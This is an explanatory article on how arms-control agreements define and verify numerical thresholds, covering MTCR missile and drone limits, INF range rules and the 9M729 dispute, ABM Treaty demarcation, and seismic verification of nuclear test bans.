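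The guidelines cover lighter loads with a separate rule. A government should apply the same strong presumption to any missile, listed or not, if it judges that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. This rule works much like the general purpose criterion and has the same weakness, because it depends on a judgement about intentions, on which governments may disagree.

### Trading load for distance

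A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so without a rule a manufacturer could quote whichever combination of range and payload fell below the line. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore tells governments to take account of the ability to trade off range and payload. It defines range as the greatest distance the system can travel with full tanks, on its best path and with no wind, regardless of any operational restriction. Payload is all the mass that the system can carry or deliver and does not need for flight.

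Suppose a firm advertises a missile that carries an 800 kg warhead 280 km. The missile weighs 6,000 kg at launch, made up of 4,000 kg of propellant, 1,200 kg of body and engine, and the warhead. The rocket equation gives the speed it gains:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

With an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second, the missile gains 2,200 × ln(6,000 ÷ 2,000), or about 2,420 metres per second. If gravity and air resistance take away 750 of that, the missile coasts at about 1,670 metres per second. Its range is roughly the square of this speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, or about 280 km.

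If the buyer fits a 500 kg warhead instead, the masses become 5,700 kg and 1,700 kg. The same steps give the results below.

| Warhead | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg (as advertised) | 1,670 m/s | 280 km |
| 735 kg | 1,715 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 1,910 m/s | 370 km |

As advertised, the missile falls short of 300 km, but it can carry 735 kg that far, so it belongs in Category I. An engineer would run a full simulation and check that the missile stays stable with the lighter nose. That could change the figures somewhat, but the lighter nose would still increase the range.

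A rocket can also trade range for payload. The MTCR handbook gives the example of a launcher that its maker specifies for satellites of less than 500 kg. Reaching orbit takes far more speed than a flight of 300 km, so the same rocket might well carry more than 500 kg over that distance.

This rule makes the threshold harder to evade, but applying it requires an engineering estimate, not just a reading of the manufacturer's published specifications. Each member makes its own estimate from the manufacturer's disclosures and its own intelligence, and the regime has no body to settle disagreements.

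### Why drones crossed the line

The annex applies the same two numbers to unmanned aircraft, which include cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. The regime exempts crewed aircraft, although many easily exceed both numbers. Horowitz (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed the difference to the state of the technology in the 1980s. Most drones then were either one-way targets for missile tests or very short-range reconnaissance aircraft. The regime's founders worried that a state might load one with a weapon of mass destruction and use it as a cruise missile.

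Modern military drones fly for hours or days, watch the ground, sometimes fire guided missiles, and return. Michael Horowitz wrote that by 2017 the United States found it harder to export an unarmed MQ-9 Reaper drone to a NATO ally than an F-35 fighter. A state could still fly a drone carrying a nuclear weapon into a city, but it could do the same with a crewed aircraft.

The definition of range widens the gap, because it counts one-way distance for drones. A drone that can patrol 200 km from its base and return has a range of at least 400 km under the annex. One-way distance is the right measure for a cruise missile, which doesn't return. The rule catches some large drones that scientists fly over hurricanes to improve forecasts.

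Manufacturers also designed or described their products to fit the limit. Horowitz reported that China's armed export drones, the CH-3, Wing Loong and CH-4B, generally had published payloads just under 500 kg. The Israeli firm IAI listed a 450 kg payload for the version of its Heron TP drone that it sold to India, while Israel's own version was in Category I. Horowitz saw no meaningful difference in capability between 450 and 500 kg, and noted that nobody could verify the published figures. A drone that can fly for a day carries far more fuel than it needs to travel 300 km, so its owner could replace some of the fuel with cargo if the airframe could bear the load. A 450 kg payload on such a drone should therefore prompt a closer look under the annex's trade-off rule.

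The overly broad limit did not keep armed drones scarce. China is not a member of the regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. By Horowitz's count in 2017, China had reportedly sold armed drones to ten countries, while the United States had exported them only to Britain and had approved arming the Reapers it had sold to Italy. He concluded that the rules were changing who supplied armed drones and encouraging other countries to build their own. He wanted members to exempt drones, as they exempted crewed aircraft, so that the limits on missiles would not lose credibility too.

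### Washington changes its reading

The United States first tried to change the rule for all members. It presented a paper to the other members in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed moving slower drones into Category II. The proposal included a method for determining a drone's top speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that the change would not cover cruise missiles, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). American officials revised the plan several times and presented a new version at the October 2019 meeting in Auckland, but the members did not reach consensus.

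On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change alone, treating Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The policy covered General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021) added the policy to the Commerce Department's export rules on 12 January 2021. The strong presumption would still apply to a slow drone if the buyer intended to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or if there was a risk that someone would divert it to that use.

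Speed became another proxy, alongside range and payload. It separates most drones from most cruise missiles, since the MTCR handbook puts most drones at 360 to 640 km/h and cruise missiles typically at high subsonic speeds. Some cruise missiles, however, fly at about 610 km/h, below the American line. The 2018 proposal excluded cruise missiles by definition, but the operative text of the January 2021 rule gives only the speed and leaves the rest to the review of each application.

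Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, made the official case for the policy in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* (2020). He said the limit had largely shut members out of a growing market and left it to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. He also argued that the United States was keeping its promise, because evidence can overcome a presumption, as in a criminal trial, and a government may explain in advance when it will consider one overcome. He admitted that a change by the whole regime would have been better, and blamed the failure to achieve one on at least one member's "reflexive opposition" to American proposals.

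His legal point is sound but incomplete. The guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government, but they also say that governments will approve Category I exports only "on rare occasions". A rule that sends a whole class of aircraft to ordinary review fits poorly with that wording, even if few sales follow.

The critics worried mainly that other producers of drones and missiles would sidestep the guidelines too, as Kimball (2020) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". She also doubted that it would win many sales, because the market was moving to smaller drones that Category I did not cover. Senator Bob Menendez objected that the decision made exports of deadly weapons to human rights abusers more likely.

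The evidence on lost sales is mixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about twenty more licence applications a year, but its figure left out military drones, which the State Department licenses. There was demand for large military drones, with Saudi Arabia asking in spring 2025 for more than 100 MQ-9s, according to Reuters. CSIS says the restrictions are why Ukraine was flying Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022. But Turkey is a member of the regime, so its success does not show that suppliers won customers by staying outside.

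In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports of missiles and space rockets, as well as drones, to certain partners with strong export controls. The strong presumption of denial remained in place. Wilson and Swope (2025) welcomed the change in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, arguing that Washington had long turned the presumption into a "policy of denial" that neither allies nor rivals had matched.

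On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. A US official told Reuters that the country would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025) reports that the policy could allow the Saudi order to go ahead. The policy applies to American exports much of what Horowitz had recommended for the whole regime.

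Vann Van Diepen, who had led American work on the regime, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the controls on drones could make it legitimate to relax those on ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads, since armies were using such missiles more and more. The January 2025 policy took a step in that direction, though only in one member's practice. In his brief, Karako now argues for a presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles, on the grounds that missiles have become ordinary weapons and no longer reliably indicate nuclear ambitions.

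The danger that the original rule guarded against is harder to assess. Two RAND Corporation studies, in 2014 and 2018, played down the risk that states would turn exported drones into cruise missiles for weapons of mass destruction, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether any state is trying to. That supports easier rules for drones, but it doesn't answer the objection about precedent, because a founding member of the regime has largely stopped applying the numbers to one class of weapon while they remain in the annex.

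### How the INF Treaty measured range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required its two parties to destroy their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and banned them from making or flight-testing new ones. The ban applied whether a missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so nobody had to decide which missiles were "nuclear-capable". It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

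It set range in three ways, as the text that FAS publishes shows:

- For missiles that already existed, Article III simply lists the banned types by name.
- For any other ballistic missile, range means the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it.
- For any other cruise missile, range means the distance it can fly "in its standard design mode" until its fuel runs out.

The listing mattered most for the Soviet SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka. Moscow declared a maximum range of 400 km, below the limit, although engineers could have extended it with upgrades, according to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), an article in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. The treaty names the SS-23 as a banned type, so the Soviet Union had to scrap it regardless of its declared range. Moscow still resented the concession in 1989, when NATO was considering a new short-range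 missile. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze warned publicly that Moscow might suspend the destruction of its SS-23s. Two weeks later, NATO put off deploying the new missile.

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, whereas the export regime goes by what the design could do. Under the treaty, a missile that could fly 600 km would count as a 450 km missile if it was never tested beyond that distance. The other side could check range by tracking test flights with radar and satellites, without calculating what a closed missile contained. The cruise-missile rule was harder to evade with short tests, but also harder to check from outside. A 480 km flight shows only that the missile can fly at least that far, unless the observer also knows that the tank was full at the start and empty at the end.

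Under the treaty, a state could also conduct land-based tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

### The dispute over the 9M729

American officials privately raised the matter of a new Russian ground-launched cruise missile in 2013, and in July 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with it, without naming the missile. The United States identified it as the 9M729 in late 2017, and a year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the case in public. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the accusation developed.

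Coats said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance "well over" 500 km, which the treaty would have allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, to distances below 500 km. Each set of tests could look lawful alone, but if the missile was the same in both, Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly well past 500 km when fully fuelled, and the treaty banned every missile of that type. Coats said that Russia seemed to have designed the tests to disguise this, and that it had finished the programme by 2015. By late 2018 American officials counted several battalions with the missile.

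Russia at first refused to acknowledge such a missile. After the United States published its name, Russia accepted that the 9M729 existed but denied that it had ever flown, or could fly, to a banned range. In November 2018 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on 18 September 2017, and that it flew "less than 480 km".

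In January 2019 Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to demonstrate that launchers at its missile-defence site in Romania could not fire cruise missiles of that kind. The United States refused and said Russia must destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. General Mikhail Matveevsky, the head of Russian artillery, gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km, according to AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019). Russian officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older missile, the 9M728, only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, and Washington argued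 that displaying a canister could not resolve questions about the missile's range in flight.

The United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The INF Treaty was under pressure over compliance, and also because it bound only its parties, leaving other countries free to build the missiles it banned. In 2007 President Putin proposed that both sides leave the treaty, according to CSIS, which says Washington declined because the treaty favoured the United States.

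### Evidence that could have settled it

The two claims were far apart. If both had been close to the limit, a measurement might not have settled the question. A cruise missile that burned 0.3 kg of fuel per kilometre, for example, would need 144 kg to fly 480 km and 150 kg to fly 500 km, and an inspector could easily miss the 6 kg difference. But Washington alleged a range "well over" the limit, which would require enough extra fuel to take up visible space. Inspectors who opened a 9M729, measured its tank and knew how much fuel its engine used could have told whether the added length held fuel or a bigger warhead.

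American inspectors would have had to choose the missile themselves from a deployed battalion, because Russia could otherwise have prepared a special one with a small tank. A monitored flight would have needed the same safeguard, along with a check that the tank was full at launch and that the engine ran until the fuel was gone. No American checked either condition on Russia's flight of September 2017. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Geneva offer would have met these conditions, so it is hard to judge how much the United States gave up by refusing it.

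The American case also depended on the claim that the missiles tested from the fixed and mobile launchers were the same type. Radar tracks of the long flights, together with signals or images linking both sets of tests to one missile, could have shown this. Washington gave Russia the test coordinates, the names of the companies involved and the designation of the launcher's chassis, but it published its conclusions without the underlying data. Other governments had to decide whether to trust American intelligence, much as governments did with Novichok before 2018.

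Russia held the most direct evidence, its own test records and missiles, but by then it had no duty to open either. The treaty's on-site inspections ended on 31 May 2001, after the agreed 13 years, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The treaty still had the Special Verification Commission, where the parties discussed complaints, but the commission had no inspectors of its own. It met over the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017, and neither Russia nor the United States changed its position at either meeting.

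## Missile-defence tests and nuclear tests: terms two rivals had to define

The INF Treaty classified new ballistic missiles by how far they had flown in tests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed fifteen years earlier, also relied on tests but set no distance or speed. It barred both sides from testing non-ABM weapons "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. For the next 25 years, American and Soviet officials, and later Russian ones, argued about what it meant. The same governments also negotiated limits on nuclear explosions, first 150 kilotons and later zero.

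### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, together with a temporary freeze on launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Many officials believed that neither country would limit its missiles if the other built a nationwide defence, because it would want enough missiles to overwhelm that defence. The treaty allowed each country two small defended areas, cut to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors in each.

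Satellites could count launchers at a known site, but missiles for shooting down aircraft posed a harder problem. They were already legal and both countries had them, yet improved versions with better radars might also stop a nuclear warhead. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists) therefore forbids each side to give such weapons "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or to test them in an ABM mode. Article II counts any missile "of a type tested in an ABM mode" as an ABM interceptor, so one test could change the legal status of every missile of that type.

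The ABM Treaty defined neither "tested in an ABM mode" nor "strategic ballistic missile". The American delegation gave its interpretation of the first phrase on 7 April 1972, in a statement published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The United States would consider a missile tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile, flew in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same test range, or climbed higher than a defence against aircraft would need. The delegation offered these only as examples, and its statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

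In 1972 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told the Senate that tests of other weapons should stay below a target speed of 2 km per second and an intercept altitude of 40 km. Officials called these rough limits the "Foster Box". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a test outside the box was not a violation and only triggered a closer review.

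The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could discuss doubtful cases. The commission took six years to agree on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode". Under its *Agreed Statement* of 1 November 1978, an interceptor meets the definition if an ABM radar guided it in an attempt to intercept a strategic missile, whether or not it hit, or if it left an ABM launcher under the guidance of an ABM radar. A launcher meets the definition if it has fired an ABM interceptor, and a radar does if it has tracked and guided one.

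Under these definitions, whether a new missile is an ABM interceptor depends on whether the radar guiding it is an ABM radar, and the radar's status depends partly on the missile's. This circularity matters little when a test uses equipment that both sides already recognise, but the definitions give little help with a system made entirely of new parts. The statement also sets no numerical threshold for the target, whose flight only needs to have "the characteristics of the flight trajectory of a strategic ballistic missile".

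Much of the rest of the statement consists of exemptions. Radars that track satellites, give early warning or serve as test instruments do not count, nor do radars that happen to detect a passing strategic missile while doing another job. The parties also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time on a shared range. In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) went further, with each side agreeing not to launch strategic missiles towards such a range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment was operating there. Rules about timing were easier to check than rules about purpose, because an observer needed to know only what was operating and when.

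### The "broad interpretation"

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It aimed to defend against nuclear missiles and included work on weapons in space. Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. But the negotiators had also foreseen ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and in Agreed Statement D they promised to discuss specific limits if anyone created one.

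On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of these new systems and banned only their deployment. Until then American officials had told Congress and allies that Article V covered new technologies too. McFarlane's reading became known as the "broad" interpretation because it gave developers more room, and the earlier reading became known as the "narrow" one.

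Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the next day that the legal question was "ambiguous" (*ABM Treaty Interpretation*). Both governments agreed that the word "create" in Statement D could include research, development and testing, so the statement might imply permission for all three. Some lawyers thought the treaty as a whole restricted that permission to fixed systems on land, and others disagreed. The negotiating record did not settle the matter. The Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, and the Soviets had reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment.

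Nitze also warned that if Washington insisted on the literal wording of isolated sentences for its lasers, it would weaken its own case against a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States had revealed in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was about 800 km from the nearest border. Another agreed statement made an exception for radars that track objects in space, and the Soviet Union relied on reading that exception by itself. The American complaint depended on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. Nitze added that the traditional reading already left room for the administration's planned five-year, $26 billion programme.

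Reagan declared the broad reading fully justified on 11 October but ordered SDI to keep within the traditional one, according to a chronology by FAS. The argument then moved to Congress. In 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad reading, while Senator Sam Nunn relied heavily on the ratification record to reject it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The record was strong evidence of what the Senate had approved but weaker evidence of what Moscow had accepted, since Nitze thought the Soviet Union considered itself bound only by the treaty's articles and the understandings it had agreed to in writing.

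Both governments had kept to the narrow interpretation for 15 years by then, and their conduct was probably the best guide to what they both understood the treaty to mean. The Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told Congress that the narrow interpretation was correct.

### Speeds and ranges, 1993–1997

The next dispute arose from defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not limit. Iraq had fired dozens of Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and the United States wanted *theatre missile defences* that could stop better missiles than Scuds. But the parties had never agreed which missiles counted as strategic. In 1972 they had included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km, because a submarine could bring it close to the American coast. By the 1990s both countries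 had retired missiles of that kind, while China had a land-based one that could fly 3,500 km. A limit of 1,400 km would therefore have put many defences against regional missiles under the treaty.

In late 1993 the United States proposed that the treaty cover an interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target flying faster than 5 km per second. The Chinese missile reportedly peaked at about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 km per second.

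Moscow objected to the word "demonstrated" because an American system might be able to stop Russian warheads without having been tested against one. It proposed a line based on what an interceptor could do, set at a target speed of 3 km per second. It also wanted to limit target range to 3,500 km and interceptor speed to 3 km per second. The interceptor speed limit would have allowed the Army's THAAD, which reportedly flew at about 2.8 km per second, but not the Navy's options for defending a wide area, which needed 4 to 4.8.

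Washington wanted to judge an interceptor by its tests, which a rival can watch, while Moscow wanted to judge it by its capability, which a rival has to estimate. The INF Treaty's range rule and the missile export regime's differ in the same way.

In July 1994 the United States offered speed limits of 3 km per second for interceptors on land, 4.5 at sea and 5.5 in the air. After Republicans won control of Congress that November, the United States returned to limiting only the targets. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997, and on 26 September officials of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreements in New York. The main terms come from the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997).

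| | Slower interceptors (first statement) | Faster interceptors (second statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Target speed in tests | Up to 5 km/s | Up to 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Space-based interceptors | Not covered | Banned |
| Legal effect | The system counts as outside the treaty's limits | Each country still judges for itself whether the system complies |

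A test of a slower system that stayed within all three limits did not count as "in an ABM mode", so the parties did not need to refer to the 1978 definition, which stayed in force. Systems with interceptors faster than 3 km per second fell under different rules. Some analysts mistook this threshold for a speed limit, but the United States could still deploy a faster interceptor if it judged that the system complied. Disputes over these systems still depended on the meaning of "in an ABM mode". Washington said that Russia had no veto, while some Russian observers read the duty to consult as requiring agreement before deployment.

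The drafters also had to specify how to measure speed. A point on the equator moves at about 0.46 km per second as the Earth turns, so a missile's speed can differ by almost that much depending on whether it is measured against the ground or the stars. That difference could determine whether a missile exceeded the limit of 5 km per second. The parties chose a coordinate system fixed to the Earth. They also agreed to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 km per second.

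The target's speed needed its own limit because a limit on range alone would have allowed tests against a powerful missile fired almost straight up, which would land nearby at high speed. On an ordinary trajectory the two limits are nearly equivalent, since a missile that can fly 3,500 km reaches roughly 5 km per second.

### Why the 1997 numbers never took effect

Both statements were to enter into force together with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Many Republicans in Congress thought the treaty outdated and did not want to revive it with a new list of parties. Some thought it could lapse now that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Senate made Clinton promise to submit the memorandum as a condition of approving changes to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

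Congress had adopted the same main target numbers, 5 km per second and 3,500 km, in a defence law for 1996, so they were not the obstacle. But 22 Republican senators had complained in 1995 that additional limits on performance would produce an "ABM/TMD treaty", one that also covered theatre defences.

Clinton planned to submit the package after Russia's parliament approved START II, a treaty on offensive weapons. By the time the parliament did so, in April 2000, his administration wanted larger changes to the ABM Treaty, including permission for a site in Alaska as part of a limited national defence. It never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate.

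The old wording still constrained American plans a year later. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group found that some proposed tests might violate the treaty, including one that would use ABM and other radars together to test a short-range interceptor, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*. The 1972 statement and the 1978 definition had been written to exclude that kind of mixing. Officials said they would postpone or modify the tests if necessary.

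President Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains. When the withdrawal took effect, Bush (2002), in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said the treaty was designed for a "cold war world" that had gone. Better numerical limits could not have kept the United States in the treaty, because it now wanted the nationwide defence that the treaty was meant to prevent. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, but the Arms Control Association called this step largely symbolic because START II had never entered into force.

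### Three inspections or seven

The earlier dispute over nuclear tests raised the question of how much doubt a government should accept about its rival's compliance, which the ABM negotiators mostly avoided. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that aircraft could collect. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismometers of the time could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would spy.

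In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven, down from about twenty earlier. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but the numbers came to stand for the whole dispute. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, and neither followed from seismology.

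As a simplified example, suppose that Soviet territory produces 70 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have about a 4% chance of finding it and seven have a 10% chance. If ten are, the chance of finding at least one is about 37% with three inspections and 68% with seven.

Arithmetic alone cannot determine how many inspections are enough. An official who fears a single important test will find both numbers inadequate, but one who thinks a state would need a long series of tests, and would lose a great deal if caught, may find even three inspections a useful deterrent. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, which would have made any number of inspections more effective but their effectiveness harder to calculate.

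The talks produced only a partial ban. The treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections, and hundreds of them followed.

The arms-control scholar Nancy Gallagher concluded from this history that monitoring technology does not by itself determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Daley uses her work to explain the dispute over *decoupling*, which means hiding a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs some of the shock, so less reaches the surrounding rock. American scientists proposed the idea in 1959 and tested it in 1966 in Mississippi, where a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity produced a seismic signal about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid rock.

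The technique was therefore real, but it was unclear how much an evader could gain from it. A state would have to dig a huge hole in secret, keep the radioactive gas inside, and trust that the cavity would work as planned. Opponents of a ban emphasised what was theoretically possible, while supporters emphasised how difficult evasion would be and the consequences of getting caught. Instruments could narrow the range of reasonable answers, but officials still had to choose how much risk to accept. Some cited uncertainty because they opposed a ban for other reasons.

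### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. Any test near the limit was large enough for distant seismometers to detect, but the limit also left both countries free to continue most of their weapons work. The treaty relied on each side to measure the other's explosions from outside the other's territory.

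A seismologist measures the strength of the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth and expresses it as a *body-wave magnitude*, written m. Magnitude rises by a roughly constant amount each time the yield grows tenfold, so the relation has this form:

m = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

b is about 0.8, and a depends on the test site. The American site in Nevada lies above hot, partly molten rock that absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, hard rock that carries the waves with little loss. The same explosion therefore registers about 0.4 of a magnitude higher in Kazakhstan. Seismologists later published formulas for the two sites that show how much this difference matters.

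| Measured magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula (m = 3.92 + 0.81 log yield) | Yield by the Kazakhstan formula (m = 4.45 + 0.75 log yield) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | About 160 kt | About 45 kt |
| 6.0 | About 370 kt | About 115 kt |
| 6.1 | About 490 kt | About 160 kt |

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would estimate a yield of more than 450. American agencies knew about the difference and corrected for it, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. They could measure their own explosions in Nevada directly, but had no Soviet test of known yield to check the formula for Kazakhstan.

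The negotiators had anticipated this, and a protocol to the treaty required each side to give the other the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past explosions for calibration. But the exchange was due only after both had ratified, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime, so it applied for 14 years without the data that would have made it easier to check.

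In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Some seismologists outside the government, notably Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, thought the estimates of Soviet yields were too high because the correction for geology was too small. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates by about a fifth, according to press reports.

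Random error further weakened the accusation. American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to a *factor of two*, meaning a 95% chance that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. At that accuracy, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit. About one in five would appear to exceed 200 kilotons, and the highest reading in a series of ten would typically be about 250. An analyst should therefore expect a few high readings from a country testing right up to the limit. The proper check is whether the whole distribution of estimates fits a ceiling of 150. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the statistical studies and concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

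Because weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask about them. The rule was sensible, but it required both sides to distinguish a slight breach from measurement error, which they could not do from a distance.

### The joint experiment of 1988

Private scientists gained access first, through a 1986 agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site. The readings helped confirm that the rock there carried seismic waves unusually well.

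The governments then ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two sides had agreed on a yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons for each explosion. Both teams used seismometers and CORRTEX, a method Washington preferred. In CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. The speed of the shock gives the yield, with an error of about 30% for large explosions.

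The Soviet explosion registered a magnitude of about 6.0. The Nevada formula would have put its yield at about 370 kilotons, a gross violation, but measurements beside the hole could now show that it was not a violation. Knowing the size of this one explosion, seismologists could recalibrate their estimates of others at the same site.

CORRTEX worked poorly for small explosions, and it required foreign technicians to spend weeks at a nuclear test site, close to a device whose design the host wanted to protect. Seismometers revealed less about the weapon but gave less certain yield estimates. The new verification protocol, signed by Presidents Bush and Gorbachev on 1 June 1990, allowed both methods. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock at the site or use seismic stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors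 to examine the rock around the explosion.

The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the governments had spent 16 years arguing about how to measure the limit. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, and the United States carried out its last in September 1992, so both had stopped testing within two and a half years of agreeing on a method.

### From a number to zero

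The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define "explosion". The five recognised nuclear powers had first looked for a low yield limit. American officials had considered the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, Russia ten tons and France a few hundred tons. Each limit would have allowed the small experiments its advocate found useful, and the lower limits could not be checked from a distance. In August 1995 France and the United States backed a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers followed.

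They called the result *zero yield*, but the nuclear energy released in a permitted experiment is not exactly zero. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. If each fission causes on average fewer than one further fission, the chain reaction dies out and physicists call the plutonium *subcritical*. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows and the plutonium is *supercritical*. The American government interprets the treaty as allowing subcritical experiments but banning any explosive experiment that goes supercritical, however little energy it releases. Only scientists at the experiment can measure whether it crossed that line.

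The negotiators omitted a definition because a long list of permitted and banned experiments could have delayed the treaty and created new loopholes. Critics in the US Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999, argued that other states might read the ban less strictly. Supporters could point to the negotiating record and to Russian officials, who told their parliament in 2000 that *hydronuclear* tests, which release a very small amount of fission energy, would contradict the treaty. This is good evidence of a shared meaning, but not that everyone has complied with it.

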